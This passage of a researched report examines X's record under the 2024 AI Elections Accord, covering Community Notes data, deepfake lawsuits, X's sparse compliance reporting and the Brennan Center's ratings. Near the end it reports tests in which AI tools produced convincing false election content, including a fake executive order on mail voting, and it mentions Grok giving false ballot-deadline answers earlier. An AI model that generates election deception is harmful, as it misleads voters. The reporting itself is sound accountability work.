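Most research on Community Notes concerns misinformation in general, and some of the findings favor X. Fernández cited outside studies in which users reposted a post 50% to 61% less after it received a note, and authors deleted 80% more posts. Another study found that 97.5% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were accurate. But these results cover only notes that passed the test and appeared, so they do not show how many misleading posts never got one.

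CCDH tried to measure that for the US election. Its researchers started with more than a million notes and kept those written between 1 January and 25 August 2024 that contained words such as "ballot" or "voter". They then selected posts whose notes had at least 150 ratings and that independent fact-checkers had found false or misleading. This left 283 posts with 2.9 billion views.

Of the 283 misleading posts, 209 (74%) had an accurate note that contributors had proposed but X was not showing. Those 209 posts had 2.2 billion views. Only 20 of the 283 displayed a note, and the other 263 (93%) showed none. The 74% is a share of misleading posts, although CCDH presents it as the share of accurate notes that users never see. If all 20 displayed notes were accurate, X failed to show the note on 91% of the posts that had an accurate one, so CCDH's headline figure understates its finding.

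The sample leans toward bitterly disputed posts, because those are the ones that draw 150 or more ratings. CCDH also counted a note as accurate only if it linked to a fact-check and agreed with one, and many X users distrust fact-checkers. The rates would probably be better for a random set of misleading posts, but they are still poor for the posts that matter most in an election.

Notes also arrived late. The 20 posts that displayed a note had 50 million views, about 13 times as many as the notes. When the activist Laura Loomer claimed that Biden was having a medical emergency on Air Force One, the note took nearly 16 hours to appear. Her post got 23.3 million views and the note got 661,100. X can display notes faster than that, since the median delay in the first days of the Israel-Hamas war was five hours, according to Fernández.

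Keith Coleman, the X vice president in charge of Community Notes, defended the high bar as the reason notes are effective. In a statement in Broadband Breakfast's *Crowd-Sourced Fact Checks on X Failing*, he said that thousands of notes on elections and politics had cleared it in 2024, and that people had seen hundreds of them tens of millions of times in the previous month. Both sides' figures can be right, since tens of millions of views is a lot for corrections but still small compared with the billions of views for misleading posts.

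The pattern was similar on Election Day. Poynter (2024) examined 849 notes on 166 popular posts about the US election. Only 55 of the posts made claims that could be fact-checked. Raters had found 24 of the notes helpful, or just under 3%. A low percentage is expected because contributors often propose several notes for one post, but 24 notes could cover at most 24 posts.

None of this measures how well Community Notes dealt with AI media. CCDH's word filter kept only notes that mentioned voting, so it would have missed a note that just said "this image is AI-generated". The Harris video is CCDH's one clear AI example.

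### How much AI deception mattered

AI fakes seem to have been a small part of the deception that US voters saw on X in 2024. Corsi, Marino and Wong (2024) studied synthetic media on X that users' annotations had identified. The amount grew over time and jumped in March 2023, after Midjourney released a new version. Most of it was neither political nor malicious, although deepfakes of political figures kept appearing. The study came out in June 2024, before Grok could make images and before the last months of the campaign. It also did not include fakes that nobody had annotated.

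CCDH's sample suggests that most misleading election posts made false claims that took no special software to produce. Of the 209 posts with an unseen correction, 79 claimed that the 2020 election was stolen, 73 that Democrats were importing illegal voters, and 24 that voting systems were unreliable. CCDH had earlier found that 50 of Musk's posts containing false or misleading election claims had 1.2 billion views in total, and none of those posts had a note.

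Ordinary editing could also mislead. In August 2024 the Harris campaign's X account posted a five-second clip of JD Vance saying that Democrats attack Republicans as anti-union "and sometimes the shoe fits". The clip ended just before Vance said this did not apply to himself or Trump. The accord did not cover the clip because it was a cheapfake, a misleading video made without AI.

The Harris video is a partial exception. It accounted for about 6% of the 2.2 billion views in CCDH's group of uncorrected posts, mostly because of who shared it. Indicator argued in July that such videos mainly entertain committed partisans, and predicted that AI election content might turn out "dumb rather than dangerous". The later evidence fits that forecast fairly well. However, views and post counts cannot show whether a fake changed anyone's vote, and a fake aimed at one town could do damage without appearing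 in a national sample.

### X's lawsuits over deepfake laws

California and Minnesota passed laws against election deepfakes, and X sued to block them. The accord does not require signatories to support legislation, so X broke no commitment by suing. But the lawsuits show how X sees its responsibility for what users post.

California's law, AB 2655, required large platforms to let residents report deceptive digital media about candidates and election officials. A platform had to reply within 36 hours and remove or label covered content within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom said the Harris video should be illegal and announced that he had signed a bill to make it so. AB 2655 exempted satire and parody but didn't define them. When a judge asked about the video at a hearing on a related law, the state's lawyers would say only that it could be argued either way.

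X told the appeals court that it handles about 170 billion posts a year, and that the law would cover at least 866 candidates in 2026. Officials could sue a platform for removing too little but not for removing too much, so a cautious company would delete lawful jokes. These are serious objections to a legal duty to judge every fake correctly, but they barely apply to Musk's post, because everyone agreed that the voice was fake and that the account belonged to X's owner.

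Judge John Mendez ruled for X on 5 August 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. The ruling rested on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2025), issued two weeks later, bars California from enforcing the law against X and the video platform Rumble, and leaves the free-speech claims undecided. California appealed. In its March 2026 reply, X argued that Congress passed Section 230 partly to encourage platforms to regulate themselves. If that is right, voluntary promises like the Munich accord matter more, because they are much of what remains when states cannot impose duties.

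X has had less success in Minnesota, where it is a crime to knowingly share election deepfakes with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. In July 2025, a federal court paused X's constitutional claims but let its Section 230 claim go ahead, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). Judge Laura Provinzino rejected that claim in December. She ruled that X had no standing because it had not shown that it was likely to spread deepfakes with the intent the law requires.

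In a ruling quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, Provinzino noted that X claimed to play "an uninvolved, backseat role". That claim is hard to reconcile with Fernández's letter, which described safety teams on alert and an enforcement team assessing manipulated media against three criteria. X made the claim in a lawsuit after the accord had lapsed, so it is not direct evidence of what X's staff did in 2024.

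Kohls, who made the Harris video, has challenged the Minnesota law separately. MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an order denying him and a state legislator an injunction. X has amended its own complaint. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has asked the judge to dismiss that version too, arguing that X still has not shown a credible threat of prosecution.

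## What X reported about its compliance, and how other signatories compared

The accord's last four commitments concern sharing with other companies, informing the public, working with experts and educating voters. Outsiders can see little of this work, so most of the evidence is what each signatory chose to report. X had three opportunities to report in the accord's first year and used one.

### One report out of three

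On 14 May 2024 Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent the signatories nine questions and asked for answers within ten days. In the letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024), he praised the pledge but called its commitments "high-level", and wrote that the accord's impact would depend on how well the companies' measures worked and how long they lasted. X answered on 7 June, two weeks late. According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), about 85% of signatories gave Warner some information.

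The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), published on the accord's website in September, contains 14 companies' accounts of their own progress, including those of Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, but none from X. Grok had been making pictures of candidates for several weeks by then, so the update was an obvious place for X to explain its precautions.

The Brennan Center emailed signatories on 18 December to ask what they had done, with a deadline of 16 January 2025. Twelve replied, but X did not. The deadline was not strict, since the Brennan Center counted Amazon's reply, which was sent on 28 January (Schrantz 2025).

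The accord set no reporting schedule, so X broke no explicit rule by skipping two of these opportunities. But its only report covers just the first 16 weeks of the accord. X did not report to any of these three audiences on its compliance during the remaining seven months or so, which included the false ballot-deadline answers, the Harris video and both image generators.

### What the June letter contains and omits

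Roughly half of Fernández's letter is about Community Notes. It also covers X's rules on manipulated media, impersonation and civic integrity. The civic integrity policy bans misleading people about when, where or how to vote. Fernández wrote that X would label posts that broke the policy and stop users from liking or reposting them.

X was most concrete about its work with officials. It said it had held webinars for secretaries of state and state election directors, and was joining local officials in several states for tabletop exercises (rehearsals for an election emergency). It also said it was giving state attorneys general access to its portal for reporting illegal content, and had offered nonprofit groups in the European Union training on its safety tools.

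Fernández answered Warner's question about reporting impersonation fairly well, but left large gaps in other answers. Warner asked what X was doing to attach provenance signals to media made with its products, and Fernández mentioned neither watermarks nor signed metadata. Warner also asked whether X would join a shared database of content that broke platforms' rules. Fernández replied only that X would "continue to explore ways to collaborate with fellow signatories".

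One question, for companies that offered generative AI products, was how victims of impersonation could report content made with the company's models. Fernández did not answer it or name Grok, and came closest with a passing reference to "our experimentation with new tools and services".

This omission is less serious because Grok could not make images until two months later, and Fernández may not have known that it would. But X was already offering its subscribers the generative AI chatbot when Warner asked. Fernández did not use the letter to argue that Grok was xAI's responsibility, if that was X's view.

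### The promised labels

Fernández gave no date for the AI label that he said X was preparing for users. X was still testing the label when Social Media Today reported on an image of it that app researcher Nima Owji had found. Techweez and Roboin's *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026) reported its release in the first days of March 2026. That was almost 21 months after the letter and 14 months after the accord's commitments ended.

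The label was optional, although Techweez reported that creators who failed to disclose AI content might face penalties. X announced one such penalty that month. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* (2026) reported that users who posted AI videos of armed conflict without a disclosure would lose their share of X's advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. X would still let them post the videos.

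TikTok, another signatory, introduced a similar voluntary label in 2023, years before X did. More than 37 million creators had used it by September 2024, according to TikTok's entry in the AI Elections Accord's update.

Fernández had also written that X was exploring ways to detect AI content. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X's head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, presented new automatic labels in November 2026, a week after the US midterms. They would show how someone had used AI in a post and why X had flagged it. O'Herlihy said X had already increased its use of automated tagging because it was much faster, but the more detailed labels were still in development.

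### How the Brennan Center rated the signatories

In February 2025, the Brennan Center published the most detailed comparison of the signatories. It checked each company's statements against the actions that the accord lists under each commitment. It judged companies more strictly where the accord uses binding language than where it only suggests actions.

The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated companies on each commitment using what they reported. A company got "met" if it described specific actions covering most of the commitment, "partly met" if it gave partial or vague evidence, and "not met" if it reported nothing. The report rated each of the three reporting opportunities separately, then used each company's best result for each commitment.

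X's ratings all come from the June letter:

| Commitment | X's rating | What the Brennan Center found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit and mark AI media | Not met | Not addressed |
| 2. Assess models | Not met | Not addressed |
| 3. Detect deceptive content | Partly met | No mention of detection technology |
| 4. Address deceptive content | Met | Rules on manipulated media and elections, plus Community Notes |
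| 5. Share with industry | Not met | Not addressed |
| 6. Inform the public | Partly met | Nothing on removals, or on deceptive AI election content specifically |
| 7. Work with experts | Partly met | No collaboration with civil society or academics |
| 8. Educate the public | Partly met | No education campaigns |

X addressed five of the eight commitments. The average for companies that replied to Warner was six.

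### X beside its peers

The Brennan Center's evaluation file also lets readers compare companies on their replies to Warner alone, which removes the advantage of having reported more often. Both rating columns below show the number of commitments met, partly met and not met, in that order.

| Company | Reports submitted | Best ratings overall | Reply to Warner alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
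| OpenAI | 3 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 2 / 1 |
| Meta | 2 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 5 / 2 / 1 |
| TikTok | 3 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 6 / 2 / 0 |
| Microsoft | 3 | 6 / 1 / 1 | 6 / 1 / 1 |
| Snap | 1 | 4 / 4 / 0 | 4 / 4 / 0 |
| X | 1 | 1 / 4 / 3 | 1 / 4 / 3 |

X comes last on both measures. Snap, which runs Snapchat, is the most useful comparison because it also answered only Warner. In its letter, Snap said it put visible watermarks on images made with its tools, had people review every political ad, and published a transparency report every six months. That one letter was enough for Snap to do much better than X, so X's two missing reports can't explain its poor result.

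The widest gap was in marking AI images. In early 2024, OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to every image from DALL-E 3. In May, TikTok began reading that metadata to label AI images and videos made elsewhere, and it later began attaching the metadata to content made on TikTok. TikTok could therefore automatically label a DALL-E 3 image posted there, provided the metadata was still in the file. X reported no equivalent measure for images made with its own AI tools or for images uploaded to its platform.

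Meta also began labelling images from other companies' generators that May, and required users to disclose realistic AI video and audio. On public education, Microsoft reported more than 150 training sessions for political stakeholders in 23 countries, with over 4,700 participants. X held similar sessions for election officials, but Fernández gave no attendance figures.

Several other signatories did no better than X. NetApp, a data-storage company, submitted nothing and failed all eight commitments. But it doesn't run a social network or offer a popular image generator, so this matters much less.

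### How far to trust the ratings

The Brennan Center's researchers assumed the companies were reporting in good faith and did not check their claims against outside evidence, so even Google's perfect score shows only that Google reported thoroughly on its own compliance.

X received its only "met" from the Brennan Center for the rules Fernández described for handling deceptive media. He did not report how many posts X had labelled or removed under its synthetic media policy. Seven weeks later, X did not label Musk's post of the altered Harris video. The rating is a reasonable assessment of X's written policies but poor evidence that X enforced them.

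At least one other company benefited from the same weakness. Stability AI got "met" for detection after telling the Brennan Center about its prompt filters and moderation team. Greene and colleagues had found that the company blocked almost no prompts about politicians until two weeks before the US election. Stability AI wrote after the election and may have been describing its newer, stricter filters, but the rating does not distinguish these from the earlier ones.

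Counting silence as "not met" can also understate what a company did. Two thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had submitted no report, but the lack of a report is weak evidence that they had done nothing. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, got five "not met" ratings overall, more than X, even though it was already labelling images that carried C2PA metadata. Microsoft had answered on LinkedIn's behalf, and the researchers counted only the passages that named LinkedIn.

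A similar objection applies to X's "not met" rating on the commitment to assess models. None of Warner's nine questions was about risk assessments, and Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also got "not met" for their replies to him. OpenAI got its "met" only by describing its testing to the Brennan Center months later, an opportunity X also had but did not take.

The "not addressed" rating for marking AI media is defensible. Fernández mentioned labels, but these were labels that users would add to their own posts, which the accord treats as a way of detecting AI content. He wrote nothing about marking the files themselves. The "not addressed" rating for sharing with industry is harsher, since he did at least mention exploring collaboration.

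If X were rated "partly met" on both, it would have one commitment met, six partly met and one not met, which would still put it well behind Snap.

The ratings also leave out Grok almost entirely, because the researchers considered only what companies had submitted and X had submitted nothing about it. They marked Snap down for failing to mention its chatbot but made no such comment about X, which, if anything, favoured X.

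### Did X keep the last four commitments?

X's record is weakest on sharing with industry. Fernández promised to keep exploring collaboration, which loosely matches part of the commitment, but he named no joint project, shared signal or industry group. X had also published the code and data behind Community Notes, which other companies could learn from. This evidence is thin, though X may have done more in private.

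X has a stronger case that it informed the public than its rating suggests. Its rule on manipulated media was public and fairly detailed, and publishing such policies may be enough on a literal reading of the accord. TikTok went further by publishing data on the AI content it had removed. X published no comparable data and did not explain its precautions for Grok's images in any of the three reports.

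Most of the outside contacts Fernández described were with governments, not with civil society groups or academics. The Brennan Center found no collaboration with civil society, which was a little severe because he mentioned nonprofit groups twice, though he named none. He also wrote that X was in regular communication with secretaries of state. That contact did not get Grok's false answers about ballots fixed quickly that summer.

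Community Notes is X's best evidence that it supported public education. Grok's link to Vote.gov also helps, though the Brennan Center could not count it because X never reported it. X described no campaign to teach voters about AI fakes, but the commitment asks only for support for such efforts, and X probably met it at a minimal level.

### After the accord lapsed

The accord's critics mostly faulted its design. Soon after the launch, the Brennan Center called the pledges "entirely unenforceable" and noted that they included no way to measure progress. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, later called them an admirable start that lacked concrete benchmarks. In its 2025 analysis, the Brennan Center proposed that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits.

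The signatories do not appear to have renewed the accord. The Munich Security Conference still had the 2024 version on its website in September 2025. Warner was still citing that version in March 2026, calling it imperfect but among "the only meaningful interventions" available before the midterms.

He made that comment in letters to 17 companies, listed in *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The list does not name X, but Warner (2026) wrote to Musk as chief executive of xAI. Every company received the same requests, some for AI developers and some for social platforms, so Musk received both sets. Warner asked developers to add signed metadata and prominent visible watermarks to AI media. He asked platforms to check uploads for such marks and to keep a public database of manipulated media that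 broke their rules.

Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms* linked the letters to the Brennan Center's finding that companies' earlier reports had been vague. It is unclear whether xAI replied.

By 2026, the companies with the best 2024 ratings also had problems. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), the Brennan Center strategist who had emailed the signatories in 2024 described tests that ran from February to August 2026. Every AI tool tested produced convincing false election content. When the team repeated its image prompts in October, Google's Gemini had stopped adding the visible watermark it had used in the spring, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had improved and now answered prompts about election fraud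 with cartoons.

California law now requires some of what the accord left to companies' discretion. Under the state's AI Transparency Act, companies must provide provenance data for the images they generate and offer the public free detection tools. When Ahmed's team retested chatbots after the law took effect, the chatbots still failed to recognise AI-generated images.
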